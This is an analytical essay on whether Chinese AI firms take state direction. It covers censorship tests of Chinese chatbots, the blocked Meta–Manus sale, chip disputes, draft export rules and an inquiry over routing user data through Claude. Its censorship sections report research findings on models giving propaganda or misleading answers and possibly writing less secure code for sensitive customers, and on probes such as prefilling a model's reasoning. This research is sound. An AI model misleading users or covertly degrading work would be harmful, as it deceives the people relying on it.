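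The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, after American officials alleged that the company was working with China's military (eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO* describes the effect on Zhipu's supplies). Zhipu said at the time that the decision had no factual basis. The Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of military companies in June 2026. Both had rejected that label while the department was preparing to apply it.

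These denials are weak evidence, because a company that did work for the military would probably deny it too. But being on the Defense Department's list is also weaker evidence than the list's title suggests. The law behind it covers companies that the Chinese military owns or controls, but also "military-civil fusion contributors". A company can fall into this second category because it receives certain kinds of state help or has research projects with the industry ministry.

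The drone maker DJI, which the House chairmen cite as a warning, sued to get off the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and lost in September 2025. The judge did not accept that the Party owned or controlled DJI, but he upheld the listing because the company held a state certificate for its technology centre, which brought financial benefits, and because its drones had substantial military uses.

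## Tests of political censorship in the models

Contracts and shareholder agreements are mostly secret, but anyone can question a chatbot. Many Chinese models refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests, or answer questions about Taiwan in the language of the Chinese foreign ministry. Critics often treat these responses as evidence about the company. For example, the House committee's 2025 report on DeepSeek accused it of spreading Beijing's propaganda, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

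Censored answers don't prove that a chatbot's maker is an arm of the Party. Every public chatbot in China has to meet the filing rules, so a refusal is about as likely from an independent company as from one the Party controls. Answers that go beyond the rules, or that differ between companies under the same rules, are more informative.

### Where a censored answer comes from

A censored answer can have at least four sources, and different tests detect them.

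| Source | How it works | What a tester would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns from text in which censors have removed some facts and state media repeat others | The bias remains in the downloaded weights, tends to be stronger in Chinese, and also affects foreign models |
| Later tuning | The developer trains the model to refuse certain questions or give approved answers | The bias remains in the weights but is missing from versions without the tuning |
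| System prompt | The operator adds hidden instructions before the user's question | The bias disappears when someone runs the weights without those instructions |
| Filter | A separate program blocks the question or deletes the answer | An error message appears or an answer vanishes, but only in the hosted service |

Chinese state media have also affected the training of American models. According to Fortune (2026), a paper in *Nature* found that several Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 per cent. This does not show that the Party runs Anthropic or OpenAI.

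Filters are easiest to see in the traffic between a chatbot and its users. For *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive questions to the hosted chatbots of Baidu, DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Alibaba in March 2025, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They found blocking when the user asked a question, when the service searched the web, and when the model answered. Some servers sent the user's computer a nearly complete answer before a separate program withdrew it, so the model itself had produced the forbidden text.

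Paid developer APIs can also have filters. For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 sensitive topics, and the API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. According to ChinaFile, this happened for less than 2 per cent of the questions. More than 11 per cent of the answers did not match the model's own reasoning or the question.

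Comparing two versions of a model that share the same initial training can show the effects of later tuning, because the initial training data can't explain differences between them. DeepSeek built both R1-Zero and R1-0528 on the same base model, but R1-Zero skipped much of the later tuning. Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that R1-Zero had almost no political guidance, while R1-0528 had some of the most they had seen.

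### Kimi and Qwen in "Guided Intelligence"

*Guided Intelligence* is a report by the China Media Project, a US research group, with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including foreign ones that had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. They distinguish "hard propaganda", meaning short answers full of official slogans, from "soft propaganda", which plays down criticism in an otherwise normal answer. Their tests were small and qualitative, and they asked a question three times when they doubted the first answer, so the findings are more useful as examples of propaganda than as measures of how often it occurs.

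Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking was tested in two forms. The published model, without internet access, stayed close to the Chinese government's line on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on Moonshot's international website could search the web, and it gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions about Xinjiang and Taiwan, it began an answer based on international sources, then stopped and displayed a refusal.

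The downloaded weights often followed the official line more closely than the website did, although many people expect them to be freer. Tuning had evidently put that line into the weights. On the website, foreign search results diluted it, and a filter blocked some of the resulting answers. Someone who tested only the website would have attributed all the censorship to the filter.

The website also recommended a "South Xinjiang Study Tour", run by two universities, in all six answers about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. One of the universities has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on publicity. Colville and colleagues treat the recommendation as soft propaganda, and they found nothing similar for Tibet or Taiwan. But the published model recommended no programmes, so the website may have recommended the tour only because it ranked high in the search results.

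Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 discussed Tiananmen in several languages but followed the official line on Tibet. The newer Qwen3 refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. It also aggressively defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi. Uneven tuning explains this difference better than a planned campaign, which would hardly have left out Thai and Hindi, since Beijing particularly wants influence in developing countries.

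To find out what Qwen3 had learned, the testers wrote the start of its hidden reasoning themselves. This opening said that Qwen3 needed to remember its tuning about China, and ended with the number 1 to begin a list. Qwen3 completed the list with rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. A language model will continue almost any list plausibly, so these rules can't be taken as a leaked instruction. However, CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) notes that the same method produced "neutral and objective" rules for the United States, Kenya and Belgium, so Qwen3 does seem to treat China differently.

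### Refusal rates in Chinese and English

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, a peer-reviewed study published in 2026, the political scientists Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

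When prompted in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and Zhipu's ChatGLM 10 per cent. The Llama and GPT models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. Every model that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if training data played a part. But the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, so training data can't be the whole explanation. The Chinese models also refused much less often on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the idea that they were just worse models.

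ChatGLM's low refusal rate suggests that the generative AI rules may have led to more refusals, because the version Pan and Xu tested came out before the rules took effect in August 2023. But they warn that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain the rate, and that their study doesn't prove the rules caused the refusals. Differences between languages also need careful interpretation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Claude and GPT models refused questions about political figures more often in Chinese than in other languages, while Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic.

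In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the rate for DeepSeek V3.1 at 5 per cent in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. Although the US commerce secretary used the announcement to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", CAISI's results show the same pattern as Pan and Xu's.

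That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Colville and colleagues found the same model heavily guided, but they chose questions likely to expose guidance, whereas CAISI averaged over its whole set.

### Differences between companies

Models from Chinese companies under the same regulator often respond differently, which would be unlikely if officials wrote the answers. *R1dacted* (2025) reports a test of Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 prompts assembled to study censorship in DeepSeek R1. QwQ clearly refused only 13, mostly about Tiananmen. Prompts chosen with R1 in mind will make other models look less censored, but 13 refusals is still very few.

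The generative AI rules allow such differences because they cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Alibaba can publish a fairly open model and rely on a filter in its Chinese app. DeepSeek can tune one model for the Chinese rules and publish the same weights for everyone, which is presumably cheaper than maintaining two. Companies also choose between refusing to answer and misleading. In Pan and Xu's study, DeepSeek refused less often than Baichuan, but about 22 per cent of its responses were completely inaccurate, compared with about 8 per cent of Baichuan's. One Chinese model described the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist, although that may have been an ordinary error by a weak model.

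The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, claimed in June 2026 that each new Chinese model was more closely aligned with the Party (CNAS, 2026). The legal and policy site Just Security attributes a similar finding to CAISI. Alibaba's move from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 fits this claim, but Kimi K2 Thinking was only as censored in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) did not test political answers. In October, for *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked the newer GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights. The answer began "Yes" and cited the United Nations.

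Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive topics and got balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time.

### Official views on other countries

A model that promoted official views on subjects no rule covers would be stronger evidence of state direction than one that refused to discuss Tiananmen. But the rules are broad. They forbid harming the nation's image, so a glowing answer about China's reputation could reflect overcautious compliance rather than state direction.

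CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, came closest to a proper test. In April 2026 it asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, and about Taiwan separately. The questions ranged from cuisine to political opposition. Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced material about the country in question. The table shows how often answers on the ten most affected topics scored 2 or 3, excluding answers about Taiwan. The last column covers only the question about each country's policy towards Taiwan, asked in English.

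| Model | English | Chinese | Taiwan policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% | 86% |

The models promoted official Chinese views on other countries' affairs. When Kimi was asked how Australia sees the international order, its answer soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Party's leadership. No published rule requires this, and it makes the product worse for Moonshot's foreign customers.

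State direction is still not the best explanation for these answers. The subject of the question triggered them, whatever the country's relations with China. Questions about food or geography got normal replies unless they concerned Taiwan. Ignoring Australians' questions would also be a poor way to win them over. CEIAS suggests that the filing test encourages this behaviour. The test penalises unacceptable political answers, but companies probably write the harmless questions used to check for excessive refusals. A model can therefore pass while mishandling innocent questions about elections or minorities. The companies also differed widely, with Kimi failing 69 per cent of the time on political opposition and DeepSeek 19 per cent.

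Qwen showed the contrast most clearly, as it was the worst of the four on Taiwan policy, which the rules clearly cover, but among the best on other subjects. One would expect this if Alibaba enforced the firmest limits and used its own judgement about the rest. The figures are rough because CEIAS asked each question only once and reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different hosts.

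According to CEIAS, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time, and that politically sensitive details in the prompt, such as a customer in Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50 per cent more likely. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes a similar result for an Alibaba coding model, found by a company that publishes a modified version of the model. Nobody had replicated that result by November. Deliberate sabotage would be strong evidence of state direction, since no content rule requires bad code. But neither result shows intent, and tuning a model to avoid a subject might also damage its work whenever the subject comes up.

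### The effect on users

A student who is told by a chatbot that Xinjiang has no human rights problem is equally misinformed whether Moonshot was following orders or trying to get a licence. That harm is a good reason to test a model before putting it in a school, but it doesn't show who runs Moonshot.

Yaqiu Wang of the University of Chicago told ChinaFile that Chinese censorship differs in intent from the restrictions on American models because it is "state-driven, with no avenue for appeal". That describes the regulator's intent, but a company may comply only to stay in business.

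For users, the source of an answer matters more than the motive behind it, because the source determines what they can fix. Running the weights on other servers removes the company's filter but not its tuning. Further training can help. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it acknowledged the camps. But Colville and colleagues found that none of the retraining attempts they tested had removed all the official guidance. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims built on a DeepSeek model, gave a balanced answer in English about the history of Taiwan as "its own country". When the testers misspelled "its" as "it's", the chatbot replied that Taiwan had been part of China since ancient times.

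## Cases where companies and the government wanted different things

A company that censors its model's answers satisfies the regulator and protects its own licence, so the censorship doesn't show whether it is acting out of obedience or self-interest. Most evidence about Chinese AI companies has this weakness, because companies and officials agree about a great deal. A company's behaviour is far more informative when the two disagree.

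Suppose officials want a laboratory to train on a Chinese chip that its engineers dislike. If officials direct the laboratory, the chance that it uses the chip might be 95 per cent. If it decides for itself, the chance might be 10 per cent. Using the chip then has a likelihood ratio of

0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5,

which raises a 20 per cent belief in state direction to 70 per cent. Refusing has a ratio of 0.05 / 0.90, or 0.056, which cuts the same belief to just over 1 per cent. If the engineers had liked the chip, both probabilities would have been high and its use would have shown almost nothing. The figures are illustrative.

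A company that makes all its own decisions will still usually obey a government ban, much as American companies obey export controls. Obedience is evidence that the state constrains the company, but it doesn't show who makes the decisions outside the ban.

### The sale and return of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Its founder, Xiao Hong, lived in Wuhan, where he and his partners had earlier built a browser assistant on OpenAI's GPT models. In July 2025 he moved the whole team to Singapore. On 29 December he agreed to sell the company to Meta for more than $2 billion and become a vice-president there.

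Gao and Song (2026) give the fullest account in *Manus第二季，浪子回头*, an article for the Chinese business outlet LatePost. They report that Meta first approached Manus about working together, then told the whole core team that it wanted to buy the company. The two sides signed a contract about ten days after Meta's first approach, which makes it unusually clear what the owners wanted. Several of Xiao's partners had followed him through two start-ups, and the sale was their reward.

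A week later China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with rules on export controls, technology exports and outbound investment. In March 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) and The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* both took this news from a Financial Times report that cited people with knowledge of the matter, so they count as one source.

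Gao and Song's account gives this some indirect support. They report that for months Xiao, Ji and a third partner, Zhang Tao, ran the Singapore team from Beijing by daily video call.

On 27 April the NDRC's office for the security review of foreign investment prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The one-line order gave no reasons and, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) noted, did not name Meta. The American law firm O'Melveny pointed out that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, as if to show that officials were looking past the company's formal structure to the Chinese business behind it. The firm advised that moving abroad does not exempt a company whose core technology, founders or research infrastructure come from mainland China or still have connections there.

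The legal grounds seem to have shifted during the review. The commerce ministry began with export controls and outbound investment, but the final order came from an office that reviews inbound foreign investment. Different agencies may have taken turns, or officials may have decided to stop the sale before choosing a law to justify it. The second explanation would fit Clarke's argument that the agencies' powers don't depend much on the wording of statutes.

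Meta maintained that the transaction complied fully with the law, but it began separating from Manus within days. By 12 June it had cut all operational and data-sharing ties, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). On 11 August Manus announced it would become independent again. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reports that the company planned to delete data that some users had generated since the day of the sale. By 3 September Manus was operating on its own under its original founders (TechNode, *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses*, 2026).

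Officials got what they wanted from an American company and a Singaporean one. Their two obvious means of pressure were the founders' presence in Beijing and Meta's revenue from Chinese customers, which was about $18 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, even though China blocks Meta's own services. It is unclear which mattered more. The price at which Meta gave up the Singaporean company is not public, and neither is whether Chinese investors will now own part of it.

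Gao and Song report that the founders came to welcome the outcome. Xiao had felt a little lost after the sale, and he told his team that he didn't want to watch this period of technology from the outside. The company's revenue had risen in three months from $300,000 a day to nearly $1.5 million, and none of its 150 or so employees had left. All this may be true, but founders in Beijing who depend on officials' goodwill are unlikely to complain to a Chinese reporter.

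The case is strong evidence that Beijing can reverse a completed sale, even of a company that has left the country. It is also some evidence that officials had not been directing Manus. If they had been, they would probably have stopped the move to Singapore, or at least the sale, before Meta signed. Instead they took four months to issue an order about who could own the company. During that time Manus kept releasing one or two product updates a week, and nobody has reported that officials had any say in them.

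Interventions this severe seem to be rare. Zhang (2026), in *China Prohibits Foreign Acquisition of Manus Project*, a news item from the business information service EqualOcean, calls the decision the strictest since China's current security review measures took effect in 2021. But a single decision can influence many companies. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, reports that analysts expected the decision to set a precedent, and some Chinese commentators took it to mean that founders could no longer count on selling to Americans.

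### Huawei's chips and Nvidia's

Officials want Chinese laboratories to depend less on Nvidia, while the laboratories want chips that will train their next model on time. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept working with Huawei on chips to run the finished model. The newspaper said this had delayed the release. The Carnegie Endowment had suggested a simpler reason for the delay, that DeepSeek couldn't get enough high-end chips, and both explanations may be right.

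This is the closest thing on record to state direction at DeepSeek, because the company took a costly step after officials asked it to. But "encouraged" is vague, and DeepSeek had its own reason to try alternatives because its supply of Nvidia chips was unreliable. It seems to have gone back to Nvidia because the other chips didn't work well enough, and nobody has reported that officials punished it, so its return isn't evidence of defiance either.

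A clearer conflict came in September 2025, when the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator, the CAC, had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Some had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips but stopped. The CAC did not publish an order, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was disappointed, which makes the report more credible.

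Officials were more successful at preventing purchases than at getting a laboratory to switch. The approvals they later required for Nvidia's H200 chips worked the same way. DeepSeek apparently still wanted Nvidia hardware when it raised money in October 2026.

### Passports, headhunters and investors

After R1 made DeepSeek famous, reports appeared of new restrictions on the company and its staff. The Carnegie Endowment collected several in 2025:

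- Some employees had reportedly surrendered their passports because they had access to information that could count as state secrets.
- Officials in Zhejiang province were screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders.
- The same officials had told headhunters to stop approaching its staff.
- Authorities had told leading AI researchers elsewhere to avoid travelling to the United States, in case they shared sensitive information.

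Most of these restrictions don't show that DeepSeek and officials wanted different things, though people often cite them as proof that the state had taken the company over. Any employer would be glad if headhunters left its valuable researchers alone. Liang Wenfeng was not looking for outside money in early 2025, so a provincial office that turned investors away may have helped him.

The reported passport restrictions at DeepSeek are different because employees lose the most from them. A researcher who can't attend a conference or take a job in Vancouver has a grievance against officials, and perhaps also against the employer. It is unclear whether DeepSeek objected, agreed, or proposed the arrangement itself. The accounts rely on anonymous sources and don't establish how many people handed over passports or whether they got them back.

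The restriction on Manus's founders was harsher than the measures at DeepSeek, which were meant to keep knowledge in the country. Officials wanted the two men available while they reviewed one transaction.

### The 2026 rules on taking AI abroad

In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including some not yet public. Reuters reported the talks at the time and mentioned them again in an October story, which AsiaOne carried as *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The companies had much to lose. MiniMax, for example, earned most of its revenue abroad. There is no public record of what the companies told the officials.

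The proposal that followed was narrower. On 16 October the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describe how the draft would treat different kinds of AI.

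| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export banned | Programs that generate and mutate malicious code; the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data; agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Export needs a licence | AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities; design of advanced AI chips; installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad |
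| Automatic licence or similar easing | Open releases; computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad; having chips made abroad; joint research that uses foreign resources |
| No control | Technology already public through open release or academic papers; access through an API, app or website; lightweight versions that run on a user's device |

A commerce ministry spokesperson told Xinhua that an automatic licence would more or less mean that a company could export as soon as it had reported the export. The spokesperson also said that the test was whether restricted technology moved out of China. When a programmer in Brazil pays to use a model that runs on its maker's servers, the model stays on those servers.

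The draft therefore would not affect most of the laboratories' foreign income. MiniMax sells access through apps and an API, and neither would need a licence. A German bank that wanted to run a restricted model on its own computers might have to wait for a licence, unless the developer had already published the weights.

Under the draft, a model that is already public would be exempt, but openly releasing a new one could count as an export if it contains listed technology. The company would then have to apply for an automatic licence, so officials would know about the model before foreigners could download it. If the decision to release had in practice been the company's, it would remain so, though officials could later make the licence less automatic.

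The registration rule took effect on 16 October, before the consultation was complete. Anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register and name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The rule covers sales and licences, including exports that had begun but were not complete, and cases where the owner or controller of Chinese technology becomes a foreign entity. This last case fairly describes Meta's purchase of Manus, so a founder planning a similar sale of listed technology would now have to tell the ministry beforehand.

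Officials gave security reasons for the change. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) quotes none of the companies but reports the ministry's concern that AI-written malicious code could attack important systems. Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told the Global Times, a state newspaper, that regular updates would stop other countries from cherry-picking China's most advanced technologies. Cui's reason better explains why the list also includes solar cells, although malicious code is a good reason to ban the export of hacking tools.

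### DeepSeek, MiniMax and the consultation

Six days after the draft appeared, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release models openly and license them abroad. Neither company had replied to Reuters' questions, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026). The account also gave thresholds for large models, including more than 2 trillion parameters, more than 10²⁶ operations of training computation, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

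If the announcement is accurate, both companies got approval quickly. But the same post assured AI companies that they could carry on business as usual, and approving two famous firms was good publicity for the new system. How long a less famous company would wait is unknown. The ranking threshold could also cause problems for a successful laboratory, because its model might come under control when a competitor's model falls out of the top ten.

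The consultation closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries did not appear to have published a final catalogue or a summary of the comments, so registration remained compulsory and the proposed bans and licences were still in draft. The final version may take months, as an earlier revision did. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes a draft that opened for comment on 2 January 2025, and the ministry put the restrictions into force that July.

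After the July talks, the companies may plausibly have persuaded officials not to restrict online access, since the October draft does not restrict the business that MiniMax and Zhipu depend on. But officials may have raised the stricter idea only to hear what companies thought of it, and they had their own reasons for wanting Chinese AI to sell well abroad. Minutes of the talks, or companies' written comments on the draft, would help to settle the question.

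### The inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese developers of sending customers' requests through its Claude models to collect the answers. Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges. Twelve days later The Information reported that the CAC had summoned all seven companies and was investigating two of them, DeepSeek and Moonshot, over user data that might have reached Anthropic. Staff at both had answered regulators' questions, according to *China is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, The Information reports* (Stan, 2026).

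| Company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Period in 2026 | Reported focus of the CAC inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | No |
| Moonshot | About 23 million | May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Yes |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | Not stated | No |

The CAC's choice of targets suggests that it was more concerned about Chinese users' conversations going to an American company than about copying. Alibaba accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the exchanges, so an inquiry into copying would have begun there. One of the two reporters wrote that the CAC concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples in Anthropic's report, and Anthropic said that Moonshot had forwarded users' requests without telling them. Chinese officials would have an obvious reason to be annoyed if they learned about this from the American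 company receiving the conversations.

If Anthropic is right, the companies wanted good answers to train on and were willing to send their customers' questions abroad to get them. American agencies had said that such copying probably happened with the Chinese government's awareness. An inquiry by the internet regulator, the CAC, makes it hard to believe that the CAC had approved the data transfers in advance. It doesn't refute the agencies' claim, since another part of the government could have known.

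No penalty was on record when the news appeared, and neither company had commented, so the outcome of this conflict is unknown. The report about the CAC comes from a single outlet. Anthropic is not neutral, because it competes with all seven companies, but its interest was in exposing the copying. It had little to gain from giving Chinese regulators a reason to investigate.

DeepSeek seems to have been on good terms with the rest of the state at the time. In October, state-owned telephone operators invested in the company, and the commerce ministry reportedly completed its registration. Separate agencies doing their own jobs would explain the investigation and the investment more easily than a single plan from the top, though such a plan could include both.

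### When Beijing loosens and tightens

The Carnegie Endowment argues that Beijing's treatment of AI companies follows a cycle. When leaders think China is behind in technology, they give companies more room so that the economy can grow, then reassert control when they feel strong. Economic growth also matters, because a booming economy can absorb the damage from a crackdown.

| Period | Leaders' view of Chinese AI | Economic growth | Treatment of companies |
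|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | About 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong, especially in facial recognition | 2.3% in 2020, 8.4% in 2021 | Fines, investigations and new rules on algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% in 2022, 5.4% in 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
| From early 2025 | Strong again, after DeepSeek | Weak | Support, along with closer oversight |

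In the third period, companies largely won a conflict with the CAC over its draft requirement that developers guarantee the truth of their training data. Chinese scholars held meetings and published proposed changes, and large companies, above all Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final version adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. The draft and final texts are both public, so it is certain that the requirement was softened, but it is hard to tell how much Baidu contributed.

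In the second period officials reversed their approach. They halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute in November 2020, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi right after it listed in New York. None of these companies wanted this, and all of them complied.

The technological half of Carnegie's explanation fits better than the economic half. Officials were permissive in the first period, when growth was healthy, and they stopped Ant's share sale in the table's weakest year before 2022. Carnegie says that since 2025 the two influences have pulled in opposite directions for the first time, because laboratories are confident but the economy is weak. The latest period is therefore a poor test of the theory, since strictness would be attributed to confidence and leniency to economic worry.

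The events of 2026 look mixed. Officials reversed the sale of Manus and began registering technology exports, but their draft did not cover online sales. Fear could explain the tighter controls just as well as confidence can. Reuters describes Beijing as worried by the hacking abilities of American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which Chinese companies were trying to match. A government that thought its laboratories were behind and its networks vulnerable might also want to keep its best tools in the country.

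### Daily direction or occasional intervention

The conflicts can be compared by who got their way and how well the public record supports the account.

| Conflict | What the company wanted | What officials wanted | Means of pressure | Result | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, 2023 | Rules it could meet | Strict control of data and answers | Draft regulation | Officials softened the rules | Strong: both versions are public |
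| DeepSeek and Huawei, 2025 | A new model on time | Training on Ascend chips | Encouragement | DeepSeek tried, then returned to Nvidia for training | Anonymous |
| Orders for Nvidia chips, 2025 | Tens of thousands of chips | No purchases | Instruction from the CAC | Companies stopped | Mostly anonymous |
| Manus, 2025 to 2026 | Sale to Meta | Technology kept out of American hands, apparently | Exit ban and a formal order | Officials won | Strong for the order, one newspaper for the exit ban |
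| Access from abroad, 2026 | Foreign customers | Control over the best models | Talks, then a draft catalogue | Online sales spared, registration imposed | Strong for the draft, weaker for the talks |
| User data and Claude, 2026 | Answers to train on | Chinese data kept from Anthropic | Summons and questioning | No known result | One outlet |

Officials won outright when they wanted to stop a specific transaction, such as a sale or a purchase of chips. They had less success when they wanted a company to do something difficult, and they compromised when a strict rule would have hurt a whole industry.

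The Nvidia, Manus and user data cases and the export rules all concern something crossing China's border. None of the six conflicts is about subscription prices, which customers to pursue, or whether to work on coding or video. If officials directed the companies day to day, some arguments about these matters would probably have leaked by now, as the arguments about chips did.

Chinese AI companies are therefore better described as having wide commercial freedom, with occasional decisive government intervention, than as taking daily direction from the state. The one large exception is that the government constantly controls what chatbots can say. The overall description may also fit 2025 better than 2027. Companies that must register each export of listed technology will deal with the commerce ministry routinely, and officials who see every transaction beforehand will seldom need to reverse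 one.

### Conflicts that nobody hears about

All of this evidence comes from cases that became public, and a company that obeys a quiet telephone call produces no news. Suppose companies and officials disagree 100 times in a year. In 80 cases the company gives way at once, and in 20 it resists or acts without asking. If 2 per cent of the quiet cases become public and half of the others do, outsiders will hear of

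(0.02 × 80) + (0.5 × 20) = 11.6

cases. In 10 of those the company will have resisted. An observer who relied on the news would conclude that companies resist about 86 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, but nobody has the real ones.

Some disagreements end before officials intervene, because the company anticipates their objection. A founder who expects officials to block a sale may never look for a buyer. Carnegie thinks laboratories have become more cautious about departing from what the Party seems to prefer, even where no rule applies. Such a company would appear to be acting freely, and its managers might truthfully say that nobody had told them what to do.

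News coverage also omits many decisions that companies make without government interference. If officials had no opinion about Moonshot's prices, for example, reporters would have no story. Quiet resistance goes unreported too, because companies don't publicize how they get around instructions. Baidu's lobbying in 2023 was quiet, and it seems to have worked. These omissions make officials look more intrusive than they are, while the missing cases of obedience make companies look more independent than they are. There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out.

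Evidence that neither the companies nor the government chose to release helps a little in detecting secret state instructions. Anthropic identified the seven companies from its own traffic records, and its report revealed behaviour that the CAC apparently disliked. A regulator that supervised these laboratories daily should have noticed 190 million exchanges before an American competitor reported them. Comparing companies also helps, because a secret instruction to the whole industry would tend to make them behave alike, and they differ a good deal in their prices, licences and handling of political questions. Neither check would detect a secret instruction to a single company.

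The Manus case could help measure how often companies drop plans the government opposes without being directly ordered to. Researchers could count the Chinese AI start-ups that move to Singapore or sell themselves to foreign buyers before and after April 2026. If the number falls sharply while foreign buyers are still interested, founders are probably complying with an order that officials gave to another company.
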